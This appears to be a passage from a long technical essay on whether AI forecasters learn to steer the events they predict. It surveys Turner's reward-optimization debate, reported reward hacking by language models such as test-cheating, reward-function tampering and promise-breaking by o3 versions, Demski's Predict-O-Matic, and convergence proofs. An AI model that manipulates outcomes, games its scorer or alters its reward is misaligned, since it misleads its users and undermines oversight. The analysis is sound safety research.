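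In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE. These methods adjust the policy directly from the rewards of sampled outputs, without learning a model of how actions lead to results and using it to plan. The essay still covers forecasters trained by these methods with a reward of −(p − y)² on each question. Turner thinks a similar lesson holds for supervised losses, which also change a network step by step.

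### What follows for a forecaster

A network scored on accuracy need not represent its score or look for ways to raise it. On questions that resolved before training began, several aims produce the same honest reports and earn the same reward, so training on those questions gives no reason to expect one aim over another. Once reports influence events, these aims can lead to different reports. The table applies three of them to the two earlier examples. In the linear example, 0.40 is accurate and 0.20 scores best. In the threshold example, the event's chance jumps from 0.30 to 0.95 if the report reaches 0.60. The last column covers a question whose official answer is wrong, and the forecaster has enough information to know both that answer and the true one.

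| What the forecaster aims at | Already resolved question | Linear example | Threshold example | Wrong official answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stated chance that holds once stated | Honest chance | 0.40 | 0.30 or 0.95 | Reports the truth |
| A report as close as possible to what happens | Honest chance | 0.20 | 0.95 | Reports the truth |
| The best recorded score | Honest chance | 0.20 | 0.95 | Reports the official answer |

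In the linear example, a forecaster that aims to be close to what happens, regardless of its score, misreports by just as much as one that aims at the best recorded score. Only the second behaves like a reward optimizer. So even if Turner is right that trained networks seldom aim at reward, a capable forecaster that aims at accuracy could still steer events.

A forecaster can also learn to steer outcomes without aiming to. In the threshold example, a policy that occasionally reports 0.95 earns a much higher reward when it does than when it reports 0.30. Each update therefore tends to make 0.95 more common, although the network represents neither the score nor the backers who respond to the forecast. Turner accepts that, similarly, if an AI happens to press the button while exploring early in training, the update makes pressing more likely. He advises keeping the button out of reach until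 the AI can foresee the consequences. His essay therefore supports the claim that a forecaster will not look for untried ways to raise its score, but training could still teach it a manipulative report that it has tried and been rewarded for. How often a forecaster tries such reports during training is a separate question.

### Whether a lower loss is reason enough

Critics of Turner's essay grant that gradient descent rarely finds the optimum, but they regard a strategy's lower loss as good evidence that training will find it. They argue that no reward signal matches the task perfectly, so a system that understands the world well gets more reward by doing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Training should then favour the reward-focused strategy over time. Turner replies that a lower loss is a reason to expect a result but doesn't explain how training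 would produce it, and that a learner updates only on experiences it has had.

A toy model from 2026 fills in some steps of the argument. Let P be the share of attempts in which a network reasons about its reward, S the average reward on those attempts and T the average reward on the rest. The expected reward is PS + (1 − P)T. If one parameter sets the log-odds of P, a policy-gradient step moves that parameter in proportion to P(1 − P)(S − T). For the same gap S − T, the step is about 250 times as large when P is one half as when P is 0.001. A rare habit of reasoning about reward therefore grows very slowly at first. If the network's ordinary skill at the task improves enough in the meantime to close the gap, the growth stops.

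Variety in the training tasks has the opposite effect. If reasoning about reward carries over between kinds of task but skill at each task does not, every new kind of task makes the reward-focused habit grow faster. Turner raised a similar possibility in 2022, writing that a broad curriculum might strengthen reward-based computations from many tasks at once. A network trained only to forecast would gain little from the habit, since ordinary forecasting skill carries over between questions. The habit seems more likely in a general-purpose language model trained with rewards on thousands of unrelated tasks and later adapted for forecasting. The theoretical model behind this argument leaves out a great deal, including the possibility that reasoning about reward and skill at the tasks improve each other.

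### Which target people mean

Part of the disagreement is about words. A reinforcement learning algorithm has a target, a policy with high reward, but the policy it produces may have a different target or none. Several of Turner's critics find his title misleading because it doesn't distinguish the algorithm's target from the policy's. A researcher can call reward the target of training without predicting what the trained policy will aim for, just as biologists can correctly say that evolution favours genetic fitness while knowing that people care about other things.

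The confusion does occur among experts, however. Turner reports challenging Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, over a talk in which Bengio seemed to present reward maximisation as the natural result of reinforcement learning. A reader suggested that Bengio was talking about the training process and Turner was talking about the trained policy. Turner replied that the talk was about trained policies outside their training conditions, and that its next slide cited work predicting that advanced agents would interfere with how they receive reward. Turner says Bengio later seemed to back away from the strong claim.

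### Systems that plan, and systems that learn to learn

The critics' best examples are planning methods. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, chooses moves by searching possible continuations and uses a neural network to evaluate the positions where the search stops. One critic argues that such a system does optimise reward, and that its network is a store of partly finished searches. With enough search, the network's estimates matter less, because the search reaches positions where the game is over and the result is known. When they are ahead, programs of this type also give up pieces or territory to make the win safer, because their reward depends on whether they win, not by how much.

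Turner disagrees about AlphaZero because much of its strength comes from learned estimates, which may track something that was only correlated with winning in past games. He would accept the critics' description for a system whose strength came mostly from searching on the reward itself. The dispute is therefore about how much of a system's performance comes from search at the time of use, which could be measured. The critics' description would fit a forecaster that searches among candidate reports for the best expected score, however its parts were trained. Hudson lists this kind of search as one route to manipulation.

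A model-free method can train a network that itself responds to reward, so the note about model-free methods does not settle the question. Suppose a network chooses between two buttons, and the left one gives a reward of 1 while the right one gives nothing. A simple network with no input learns to choose left, and if someone swaps the rewards after training ends, it keeps choosing left forever. REINFORCE can also train a network with a memory, which receives the rewards of its earlier choices as input, on many rounds in which the rewards sometimes swap. When the rewards swap after training, this network chooses left perhaps five more times, receives nothing, and changes to the right button. Its parameters no longer change, but it can still work out which action is being rewarded.

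Reward and the task are the same in this example, so it cannot show a network pursuing one over the other. It matters more for the claim that a learner is not drawn to rewards it has not obtained. Some forecasting systems could consult a record of their resolved forecasts and scores before each new question. If training had taught such a system to adapt to that record, it could adopt whichever way of reporting was scoring well without another gradient update, even if that way scored well by influencing the outcomes.

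People seem a natural test of whether reward becomes a learner's goal, since they plan and their brains apparently learn partly from reward. One critic holds that people do pursue reward, but clumsily. On this view, someone who refuses a machine that would supply perfect experiences is vividly imagining the family they would leave behind, and so strongly expects to feel bad. Turner instead thinks people come to value things that came with reward, such as their dogs, and refuse because the machine would turn them into someone who no longer cared about those things. He concedes that some people care a lot about reward, and that most would probably choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure. Both accounts predict these refusals, so the refusals are weak evidence for either.

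### Reward hacking by language models

By 2025, language models were regularly cheating on programming tasks, for instance by writing the expected test results into their code. Many readers took this as a refutation of the 2022 essay. In a December 2025 essay, Turner replied that "reward hacking" covers two behaviours. In reward optimization, a system tries to raise the reward number for its own sake, for example by rewriting the reward function so that it always returns the maximum. In specification gaming, it finds an unintended output that the reward function scores highly. Cheating on tests is specification gaming, which his original claim was not about. As evidence on reward optimization, he cited an experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude through a series of steps that led towards altering its own reward function. Claude altered the function in 8 of about 33,000 trials.

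Turner has withdrawn one argument he made in 2022, that networks would know nothing about reward early in training, so updates would have no thoughts about reward to strengthen. He withdrew it because language models are trained on text about reinforcement learning, and about AI systems that pursue reward, before their own reinforcement learning starts. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it. He says a published system would prove him wrong if, after standard reinforcement learning, it chose a higher reward signal over a finished task more than 70 per cent of the time in varied settings, and also tried to influence the signal itself.

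Some critics accept the distinction but doubt that it matters much, since the two kinds of system behave alike unless they can access the stored reward value. Others reply that it matters for defence, because protecting the reward function from tampering becomes far more urgent if developers expect a true reward optimizer. The distinction is also blurry. In one case, a model asked to speed up a program made the timer return zero, and the timer could count as part of the reward function or as one of its inputs.

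Steering an event is fairly clearly specification gaming in Turner's terms, and he agrees that such gaming happens often. A forecaster that makes its own forecast come true leaves the scoring program alone, and the program correctly gives it a good score. Some forecasters could therefore learn to steer even if Turner's prediction about reward optimization held for every forecaster ever trained.

### Degrees of reward-seeking

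The debate has moved beyond whether networks aim at reward or ignore it. In a review published alongside Turner's essay, Olli Järviniemi agrees that reward-seeking doesn't follow from the definition of reinforcement learning, but thinks various forms of it are very likely. Another commentator suggests that recent models such as OpenAI's o3 come close to trying to maximise how fully they have "solved the task", where the task is closer to whatever earns reward than to what the user meant. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should also take some related aims seriously. A model might seek reinforcement of each individual action, or it might seek to be deployed, whatever its reward. A forecaster that sought to be deployed would tailor its reports to whatever buyers look at when they compare systems.

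*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its actions. The paper cites Turner for the point that a model can earn high reward without doing this. To measure reward-seeking, the researchers train two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and in the other's, the two are reversed. The researchers then put both copies in a situation where finishing the task requires breaking a promise.

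They ran this test on versions of o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when its documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9 per cent of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The researchers suspect that documents about promises make any model somewhat more honest, but this would not explain the difference between the two copies, since both received such documents.

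The test falls short of Turner's criterion for a reward optimizer. No version had to choose between reward and a finished task, and none tried to alter its reward. The method also can't tell whether a model pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. But the result counts against his picture of a learner that only repeats what past rewards have strengthened. Before reading the documents, the late version broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time. Reading that the grader valued honesty cut this to 9 per cent, although the model received no reward for honesty in the process. A forecaster built on such a model might likewise change its reports if it came to believe that its scorer would reward an influential forecast, even if it had never made one.

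## The case that it depends on whether the update registers the forecast's effect

Turner and his critics argue about what trained networks in general come to aim at. Other researchers ask more narrowly whether the update to the network includes the forecast's effect on the event. Training pushes the forecaster towards the performative optimum if the update includes that effect, and towards a fixed point otherwise. On this view, the same network scored by the same rule on the same questions can end up honest or manipulative, depending on how its developers compute the update.

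### The two parts of the slope

The expected Brier loss of a report p is

L(p) = f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p².

The report enters this formula through the two penalties, (1 − p)² and p², and through the chance f(p) that decides which penalty applies. A small change in p changes both. The change in the penalties contributes −2f(p)(1 − p) + 2(1 − f(p))p, which simplifies to 2(p − f(p)). The change in the chance contributes f′(p) times the difference between the penalties, (1 − p)² − p², which is 1 − 2p. So

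L′(p) = 2(p − f(p)) + (1 − 2p)f′(p).

The accuracy part, 2(p − f(p)), is zero when the report is true. The influence part, (1 − 2p)f′(p), is zero when nobody reacts to the report. It is also zero at a report of one half, because the two penalties are then equal and the forecaster gains nothing by making either outcome more likely. In the linear example, where f(p) = 0.24 + 0.4p, the parts have these values:

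| Report p | True chance f(p) | Accuracy part | Influence part | Full slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.32 | −0.24 | +0.24 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.36 | −0.12 | +0.16 | +0.04 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| 0.50 | 0.44 | +0.12 | 0 | +0.12 |

Training lowers the report where the slope is positive and raises it where the slope is negative. An update that uses only the accuracy part settles at 0.40, and an update that uses the full slope settles at 0.20. When the report is between 0.20 and 0.40, the first update raises it and the second lowers it.

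Ordinary supervised training on live outcomes uses only the accuracy part. The toy forecaster's slope, 2(p − y), treats the outcome y as fixed, and its average is 2(p − f(p)). Researchers describe this as a stop-gradient in front of the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues write the stop-gradient as a symbol that keeps a quantity's value but sets its gradient to zero. They note that no real function does this, and that the symbol stands for a command in PyTorch and TensorFlow, two software libraries for training networks. Developers don't need the command with live outcomes, because those outcomes are produced outside the program.

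Training can therefore increase the forecaster's average loss. If the toy forecaster starts at 0.20 with a step size of 0.01, each update closes on average 1.2 per cent of the gap to 0.40, so it covers half the distance in about 58 updates. As its report approaches 0.40, its expected loss rises from 0.232 to 0.240. Each update lowers the loss on the current outcome, but the rising report makes later outcomes less predictable.

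Where these updates settle does not depend on the scoring rule. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any smooth proper rule whose G curves everywhere and for any number of outcomes, the accuracy part vanishes exactly at the fixed points. In the linear example, switching to the exponential rule moved the best-scoring report from 20 to 41.7 per cent, but supervised updates settle at 40 under either rule. So if training settles, it settles at an accurate report, even with three or more outcomes, where no proper rule makes the best-scoring report reliably accurate.

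### Why stable reports are fixed points

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues worked out this theory for deployed models. In one of their examples, a bank predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The model no longer fits the borrowers it has affected, so the bank refits it, which changes the rates again. The cycle ends when refitting gives back the same model, which is then called performatively stable.

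Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (2023), give a short proof that the stable reports for a single probability are exactly the fixed points:

- Suppose p is a fixed point, so f(p) = p. Hold the event's chance at that value. Under a proper scoring rule, no report has a better expected score than the true chance, which is p. So p is stable.
- Suppose p is stable. Then p is a best report for an event whose chance is held at f(p). Under a strictly proper rule, the only best report for such an event is f(p) itself. So p = f(p).

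The second step requires the scoring rule to be strictly proper. A rule that always gives the same score is proper, but under it every report is stable, however wrong. The equivalence also weakens for a model that answers many questions at once. A stable model is the best in its family for the data it produces, but it is still inaccurate if the family is too crude to represent the true chances.

A forecaster that learns only from old records can end up with a forecast that is neither the stable one nor the performative optimum. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the published forecast, p. If both constants in their formula are 0.2, one kind of coin lands heads with probability 0.6 + 0.2p. An analyst who studies a period when the published forecast was 50 per cent finds heads 70 per cent of the time, but publishing 70 per cent raises the chance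 to 74 per cent. The stable forecast is 75 per cent. The performative optimum is about 83 per cent, at which the coin lands heads about 77 per cent of the time.

### When retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues study two ways of retraining. In repeated risk minimisation, the developer fits the best model to the current data, deploys it, collects the data it produces and fits again. For a single probability under a strictly proper rule, the next report after p is f(p). In the linear example, a forecaster that starts at 0.90 goes to 0.60, 0.48, 0.432 and 0.413, and each round removes 60 per cent of the remaining distance to 0.40. In repeated gradient descent, the developer takes one small step on the current data and then collects new data.

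They prove that repeated risk minimisation converges to a unique stable model if the loss curves upwards at some minimum rate everywhere (strong convexity), its slope does not change too abruptly (smoothness), and a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. For the Brier score of a single probability, these conditions require the slope of f to stay below 1 in absolute value, so that a ten-point change in the report moves the event's chance by less than ten points. Their guarantee for repeated gradient descent is narrower. At a step size of 0.01, it covers slopes up to about 0.485, which includes the linear example.

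Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. Suppose an event is certain after any report below one half and impossible after any report of one half or more. Repeated risk minimisation then alternates between reporting 1 and 0 forever. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues show that retraining can fail to settle if any one of the three conditions is dropped. If the loss is linear, for example, retraining can alternate between two extremes even when the model has only a tiny influence on the data.

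Small supervised steps can converge where full refitting oscillates. Suppose f(p) = 1 − p, a perfectly self-negating forecast. Refitting takes the forecaster from 0.20 to 0.80 and back again, but small steps move it in proportion to 1 − 2p, so it settles at 0.50. In general, small steps raise a single report where the curve f lies above the diagonal and lower it where the curve lies below. They therefore approach fixed points where the curve crosses the diagonal from above and move away from those where it crosses from below.

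Real training also uses individual outcomes, which are noisy. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues show that both procedures still get close to a stable model if the developer collects enough data in each round, although the amount in their theorem grows exponentially with the number of variables describing each case. In 2020, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved convergence for updates on single samples, which is closer to how developers train networks.

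Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues also give a limit on how far a stable model can be from the optimum. For the Brier score of a single probability, the distance is at most the steepest slope of f. In the linear example, the limit is 0.40 and the actual distance is 0.20. If the slope were 0.04 and the fixed point still 0.40, the optimum would be about 0.396. So the developers' choice of update hardly matters for a forecaster that few people listen to.

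### Moving the gradient outside the expectation

Oesterheld and colleagues trace the difference between the two destinations to the order of averaging and taking the slope. Supervised training takes the outcomes that the current report produces, computes the slope of the score for each one, and averages the slopes. To find the slope of the expected score, one averages the scores first and then computes how that average changes with the report, including the report's effect on which outcomes occur. The two calculations agree if f is flat, but otherwise supervised training leaves out that effect.

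A policy gradient estimates the second quantity without the developer needing to know f. Suppose a policy in the linear example reports 0.25 half the time and 0.35 the other half. After a report of 0.25, the event's chance is 0.34 and the expected loss is 0.2325. After a report of 0.35, the chance is 0.38 and the expected loss is 0.2365. Reports of 0.25 receive more reward on average, so updates make them more common and the policy drifts down. A supervised forecaster at 0.30 would drift up, because the event happens 36 per cent of the time after that report. The policy gradient moves the other way because each reward comes from an outcome that the sampled report influenced, so comparing rewards takes the reports' effects into account.

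The downward drift is weak because the two average rewards differ by only 0.004, while single rewards at these reports typically vary by about 0.2. The policy therefore needs many samples to find the direction, and whether it then reaches the optimum depends on further conditions. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude only that policy gradients optimise for the performative optimum. They say the same of Q-learning, which estimates the average score of each possible report and picks the highest.

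On live questions with an audience, training a forecaster by reinforcement learning with the reward −(p − y)² includes the part of the slope that comes from the forecast's influence on the outcome. Training it to predict outcomes with an ordinary supervised loss leaves that part out, even though the formula for the score is the same.

Developers can keep the influence part out of a policy gradient by publishing one report and scoring another. Oesterheld and colleagues point to decoupled approval, a method from Uesato and colleagues (2020) in which the training program independently samples the action it takes and the action it evaluates. A forecasting version would publish one sampled report, wait for the event and use the outcome to score another sample. If the published report is 0.25 and the scored one is 0.35, the 0.35 report is scored on an event it did not affect. Oesterheld and colleagues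 think this method is unnecessary where developers can differentiate the score directly, but useful where they can't.

People who measure a forecaster's regret, meaning how far its total score falls short of the best alternative's, face the same choice. Oesterheld and colleagues score the alternatives on the outcomes that the forecaster's own reports produced. In the linear example, a forecaster reporting 0.20 has a regret of 0.0144 per question, because the resulting chance is 0.32 and an alternative could have reported that. A forecaster reporting 0.40 has no regret. Jagadeesan and colleagues (2022) instead score each alternative on the outcomes that it would itself have produced. By that definition, reporting 0.40 gives a regret of 0.008 and reporting 0.20 gives none. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, average regret by their own definition shrinks to zero exactly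 when average forecasting error does.

In a prediction market, the influence part shrinks for a different reason. Treutlein and Hudson consider a market that publishes a weighted average of its traders' reports as its forecast and scores each trader on their own report. A trader with little weight has little effect on the event, so their score depends almost entirely on accuracy. In the linear example, if every trader has a weight of 1 per cent, the market settles at about 39.9 per cent instead of 40.

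An update that uses the full slope does not always find the best report either. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues show that the expected loss can be shaped like a hill once the forecast's influence counts, even if it is a smooth valley for any fixed set of outcomes. For f(p) = 0.9p + 0.04, the hill peaks at about 0.51. A forecaster that starts below the peak moves to 0, the optimum, where the expected loss is 0.04. One that starts above it moves to 1, where the expected loss is 0.06. A supervised forecaster moves to 0.40 from any starting point.

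### What fixed points can cost

A forecaster at a fixed point is accurate, but its accuracy may consist in a disaster that its own forecast brought about. In the bank-run example of Oesterheld and colleagues, the chance of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

When the report is between 0.1 and 0.6, the chance of a run is lower than the report, so supervised updates lower the report towards 0.1. When the report is between 0.6 and 0.9, the chance is higher than the report, so the updates raise it towards 0.9. If a forecaster starts at 0.50, runs happen 47.6 per cent of the time at first, so its report falls and the bank is probably safe in the end. If it starts at 0.70, runs happen 71.8 per cent of the time at first, so its report rises and the bank probably fails. Both forecasters end up honest, reporting the actual chance of a run, without ever having compared the two outcomes.

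The fixed point at 0.60 is a tipping point, and chance determines which way a report near it goes. With a step size of 0.01, one bank run moves a report of 0.600 to 0.608, and one quiet period moves it to 0.588. At 0.608 the report drifts towards 0.9 by only about 0.00004 per update on average, so for a long time chance outcomes move it far more than the drift does. The forecast might also start on the wrong side of 0.60 because earlier training data came mostly from banks that failed.

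For this reason, Treutlein and Hudson claim only that a stop-gradient is safer. Its advantages, they say, are that users receive the forecaster's actual beliefs and that nothing in the training selects among fixed points to serve a goal. A stop-gradient is enough if a question has only one fixed point and that point is acceptable. If there are several, the result depends on the starting point and the procedure. They think the safest forecasters predict only what they can't influence.

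The threshold example, in which the chance jumps from 0.30 to 0.95 once the report reaches 0.60, also has two resting points. Ignoring noise near the jump, supervised training moves a forecaster to 0.30 if it starts below 0.60 and to 0.95 otherwise. Calculating the full slope exactly doesn't change this, because f is flat on each side of the jump and so the influence part is zero. A forecaster at 0.30 finds the better-scoring report, 0.95, only if it samples reports of 0.60 or above during training.

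### The intensive care unit

In the bank-run example, training can at least settle on an honest forecast. In Hudson's intensive care unit example, no honest forecast exists, because a forecast above 70 per cent triggers extra care that cuts a patient's risk of death from 90 to 20 per cent.

Small supervised updates keep the forecast near the threshold. Just below it, the average update raises the forecast in proportion to 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. Just above it, the average update lowers the forecast in proportion to 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. These updates cancel when the forecast is below the threshold five sevenths of the time and above it two sevenths. Deaths then average 70 per cent, which matches the forecast, but each patient's actual risk is either 90 or 20 per cent. If the hospital instead refits its model completely after each round, the forecast alternates between 90 and 20 per cent, and patients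 get extra care in half the rounds.

| Procedure | Forecast | Share given extra care | Deaths per 100 patients | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-scoring report | exactly 0.70 | none | 90 | 0.13 |
| Small supervised updates | hovers around 0.70 | two in seven | 70 | 0.21 |
| Complete refitting | alternates between 0.90 and 0.20 | half | 55 | 0.615 |

The best-scoring forecast is 0.70, the closest a forecast can come to 0.90 without triggering the extra care that would make it inaccurate. It is also the worst forecast for patients, because they don't get that care. Training with a policy gradient would lead to this forecast. A policy that sometimes reports 0.69 and sometimes 0.71 has expected losses of about 0.13 and 0.42 respectively, so it would soon learn to stay at or below 0.70, and this type of patient would stop getting extra care. In this hospital, a developer who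 switched from supervised updates to reinforcement learning would improve the forecaster's score but cause 20 more deaths per 100 patients.

The ranking depends on how doctors act on the forecast. If they gave care to patients with low predicted risk, because they thought those patients worth saving, a different procedure could rank first. The example still shows that a forecaster's failure to converge, which a developer would normally treat as a defect, may protect people.

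### Demski's argument about later questions

So far each report has influenced only the event it describes. A forecaster's answer to one question could also make a later question easier. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, considers this case in *Partial Agency* (Demski, 2019), which he labels "very rough intuitions". He argues that supervised learning gives a network little reason to choose its answers for this effect.

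Suppose a network shades Monday's forecast in a way that raises its loss by 0.01 on Monday but makes Tuesday's event nearly certain, which lowers its loss by 0.20 on Tuesday. Tuesday's update strengthens the parts of the network that produced Tuesday's good forecast, but does not specifically strengthen the parts that shaded Monday's. Monday's update weakens the parts that did the shading, because the shading raised Monday's loss. Shading lowers the total loss over the two days by 0.19, but no update takes that total into account.

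The shading could survive if the same parts of the network both shaded Monday's forecast and gave Tuesday's easy answer. Demski thinks this is fragile. Other parts may be just as able to give the easy answer, and they share in Tuesday's reinforcement without having been penalized for Monday's shaded forecast. He compares them to parasites and says that the manipulative part may then fail to "make rent". Training also strengthens the parts that forecast honestly on Monday.

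He contrasts this with reinforcement learning, which tracks how useful a behaviour is over time and can therefore credit Monday's shading with Tuesday's gain. For forecasters the contrast needs qualifying, because developers often treat each question as a complete episode with its own reward. A policy gradient then includes a report's effect on its own event but not its effect on later questions:

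| Update | Includes the effect on the question's own outcome | Includes the effect on later questions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on live outcomes | No | No |
| Policy gradient, one reward per question | Yes | No |
| Policy gradient, rewards summed over a series of questions | Yes | Yes |
| Policy gradient, published and scored reports sampled separately, one reward per question | No | No |

Demski does not offer this as an argument against inner optimisers, which are trained networks that contain their own goal-directed planning. In such a network, a single structure might both bias Monday's forecast and exploit the result on Tuesday, leaving no room for parasites. A commenter added that even a network that ignores later questions might tamper with the current one, for example by exploiting a software flaw to overwrite the stored answer. Demski agreed that ignoring later questions and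 not tampering with the current answer are separate properties. Another commenter, who expected trained networks to adopt simple aims, thought it very unlikely that one would adopt an aim involving a location in the computer's memory.

### The Predict-O-Matic and Maxwell's reply

Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (15 October 2019) is a story in which characters argue about whether a machine that predicts anything would manipulate the world. An engineer says that the machine's answer and the observation it expects are the same thing, so the chance of the observation given the answer "just has to be one". If a forecaster calculated this way, it would treat every forecast as self-fulfilling.

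Two days later, John Maxwell's *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019) offered money to anyone who could show how such a machine would go wrong. Maxwell argued that the machine can't condition on its own answer while it is still computing it. Its model of the world may contain an object called the Predict-O-Matic that makes accurate predictions, but nothing marks that object as the machine itself. He thought a machine would treat itself specially only if somebody wrote code for that.

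Evan Hubinger disagreed because training tends to favour simpler networks. A network that has learned both to predict and to describe the predictor that appears in its data stores much the same information twice, so he expected training to merge the two copies, and the network would then in effect recognise itself. Maxwell answered that training data seldom describe the network being trained, and that a file-compression program is not unusually good at compressing its own source code. Lukas Finnveden argued that if forecasts affect the data on which training scores them, training will favour a network that happens to model itself correctly and finds fixed points, because it will have a lower loss. He agreed with Maxwell that a network trained only on data it couldn't affect, and then frozen, probably wouldn't behave this way.

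Self-recognition matters less than this exchange suggests. The toy forecaster has no model of anything, yet it reaches 0.40 in the linear example and 0.90 in the bank run because the outcomes it learns from reflect its own influence. In his replies to Maxwell, Demski described a similar case, in which someone often asks a machine what they are going to do and tends to do whatever it predicts. Their behaviour becomes more regular, the machine learns the pattern, and the predictions that work best as suggestions become fixed, even though neither the person nor the machine is searching for a self-fulfilling forecast.

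A model that another reader proposed has the same feature. A machine predicts one of two outcomes, A or B. When it predicts A, A follows 99 per cent of the time, and when it predicts B, B always follows. The machine assumes that A has a constant chance, estimates that chance from the record, and predicts A that often. Since A happens slightly less often than the machine predicts it, the estimate falls. In the end the machine always predicts B, the more predictable outcome, although it assumes that its predictions have no effect. The drift may be too slow to matter, though. If the machine weights the whole record equally, halving the share of A takes roughly 10³⁰ times as much data as it already has. If it weights recent outcomes more heavily, as a network trained with a constant step size does, the share falls by about 1 per cent each time the machine replaces its record.

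### Which parts have proofs

Demski asked in 2019 whether anyone could formalise his argument, and much of it now has a proof for the case where a report affects its own outcome. The influence term is missing from the supervised update in a network of any size, as it is in the toy forecaster. The update to each parameter is 2(p − y) times the rate at which that parameter changes the report, and this does not include f′. The same reasoning covers later questions, since an update on Tuesday's loss contains no term for the effect of Monday's answer on Tuesday's question.

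It is much less certain where a large network ends up. The convergence theorems of Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues require a strongly convex loss, and a neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters. Oesterheld and colleagues prove convergence to a fixed point only from nearby starting reports, and only where f is not too steep. They do not analyse the speed of convergence or what happens from more distant starting reports, and they warn that learning may not converge. A network also answers thousands of questions with one set of parameters, so an update on one question shifts its answers to others. Demski predicts that honest parts of the network will crowd out manipulative ones, but nobody in this exchange proved it. Developers can also bring the influence part back by selecting among whole models.

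The proofs also concern updates, but most deployed forecasters answer questions between updates or after training has stopped. Treutlein and Hudson model what such a forecaster might do as a game between two parts of the same system. One part chooses the report that scores best under the system's current belief about the event, and the other revises the belief in light of the report. If neither part anticipates the other, the only equilibria are fixed points. If the part that chooses the report moves first and foresees how the belief will change, it chooses the performative optimum.

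They think training on historical data could produce the first arrangement, though both have the same loss on past events. A language model that reasons in writing before it answers could follow either arrangement. It could adjust its forecast until the forecast matches the reaction it expects, or list several forecasts and pick the one with the best expected score.

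## When policy-gradient training provably reaches the best policy

A policy gradient on live questions includes a report's influence on its own event, so the manipulative report maximizes the objective. Training could still stall before reaching that report, or take longer than anyone will train for. Since 2019, researchers have proved a series of theorems about when policy-gradient methods reach the best policy. These theorems are the best mathematical support for optimal-policy analysis, but they depend on conditions that a forecaster built on a large network mostly doesn't meet.

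### The softmax policy and its gradient

Most of the theorems concern the softmax policy. For one question with a finite list of allowed reports, this policy has one adjustable number θ(p), called a logit, for each report p. It makes the report with probability

π(p) = e^θ(p) / (sum of e^θ over all allowed reports).

Raising a report's logit makes that report more likely and all the others less likely. No probability reaches exactly 0 or 1, so training can approach a policy that always reports 0.20 but never reach it.

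Let r(p) be the expected reward of report p, with its effect on the event included, and let r̄ be the policy's average reward. The slope of r̄ as a logit changes is

slope for θ(p) = π(p) × (r(p) − r̄).

An update adds the step size times this slope to each logit. This raises the logits of reports whose expected reward is above the policy's current average and lowers the others. Because of the factor π(p), the logit of a report the policy seldom makes hardly moves, however good the report is. Theorists call these slopes the exact gradient, since they use the true expected rewards. Nobody knows those for real events, so in practice updates estimate the gradient from sampled reports and single outcomes.

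### Why the policy need not get stuck

With two allowed reports, the average reward follows an S-shaped curve as the better report's logit rises. The curve is nearly flat while the policy almost never makes the better report, steep in the middle and flat again near the top. Because the average reward is not a concave (dome-shaped) function of the logits, concavity cannot guarantee that any uphill path leads to the top. The older theory guaranteed only that the gradient would shrink towards zero, which could happen on a plateau far below the best policy.

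*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) gave the first guarantee that softmax policies trained on the gradient alone reach the best policy. The theorem covers a finite set of states and actions. For a forecaster, a state is a question with its background information, and an action is a report. The theorem requires a separate logit for every pair of state and action, exact gradients, a small enough step size and some chance of starting in every state. Under these conditions, the expected reward approaches the best possible value in every state. The theorem doesn't bound how long this takes, and Agarwal and colleagues conjectured that the time could grow exponentially with, for example, the number of states.

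Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, supplied a speed. They start from an inequality for a single state with one best action:

length of the gradient ≥ π(best action) × (best reward − r̄).

The gradient can therefore approach zero only if the policy's shortfall or the best action's probability does. The earlier convergence theorem rules out the second case. If c is the best action's lowest probability during training, then for rewards between 0 and 1 and a step size of 2/5, the shortfall after t updates is at most 5/(c²t). When all K actions start equally likely, c is at least 1/K. The shortfall cannot shrink much faster than this, because it is eventually at least Δ²/(6t), where Δ is the gap between the best reward and the second best.

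### Three allowed reports

The linear example, in which a report of p gives the event a probability of 0.24 + 0.4p, illustrates these constants. The forecaster can report only 0.20, 0.40 or 0.60, and it starts with a nearly honest policy that reports 0.40 with probability 0.98. This policy's average loss is 0.24016. The table gives the first exact update, with the gradient in units of 0.0001.

| Report | Expected loss | Starting probability | Average loss minus own loss | Gradient for its logit |
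|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.232 | 0.01 | +0.00816 | +0.816 |
| 0.40 | 0.240 | 0.98 | +0.00016 | +1.568 |
| 0.60 | 0.264 | 0.01 | −0.02384 | −2.384 |

The honest report also does better than average, because the occasional report of 0.60 lowers the average. The best report, the manipulative 0.20, has an advantage over the average 51 times as large as the honest report's, but the policy makes the honest report 98 times as often. The honest report's logit therefore rises nearly twice as fast, and the first update makes the report of 0.20 slightly less likely.

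For three actions, Mei and colleagues worked out when this must end. The best action's probability can only rise once its ratio to the worst action's probability reaches

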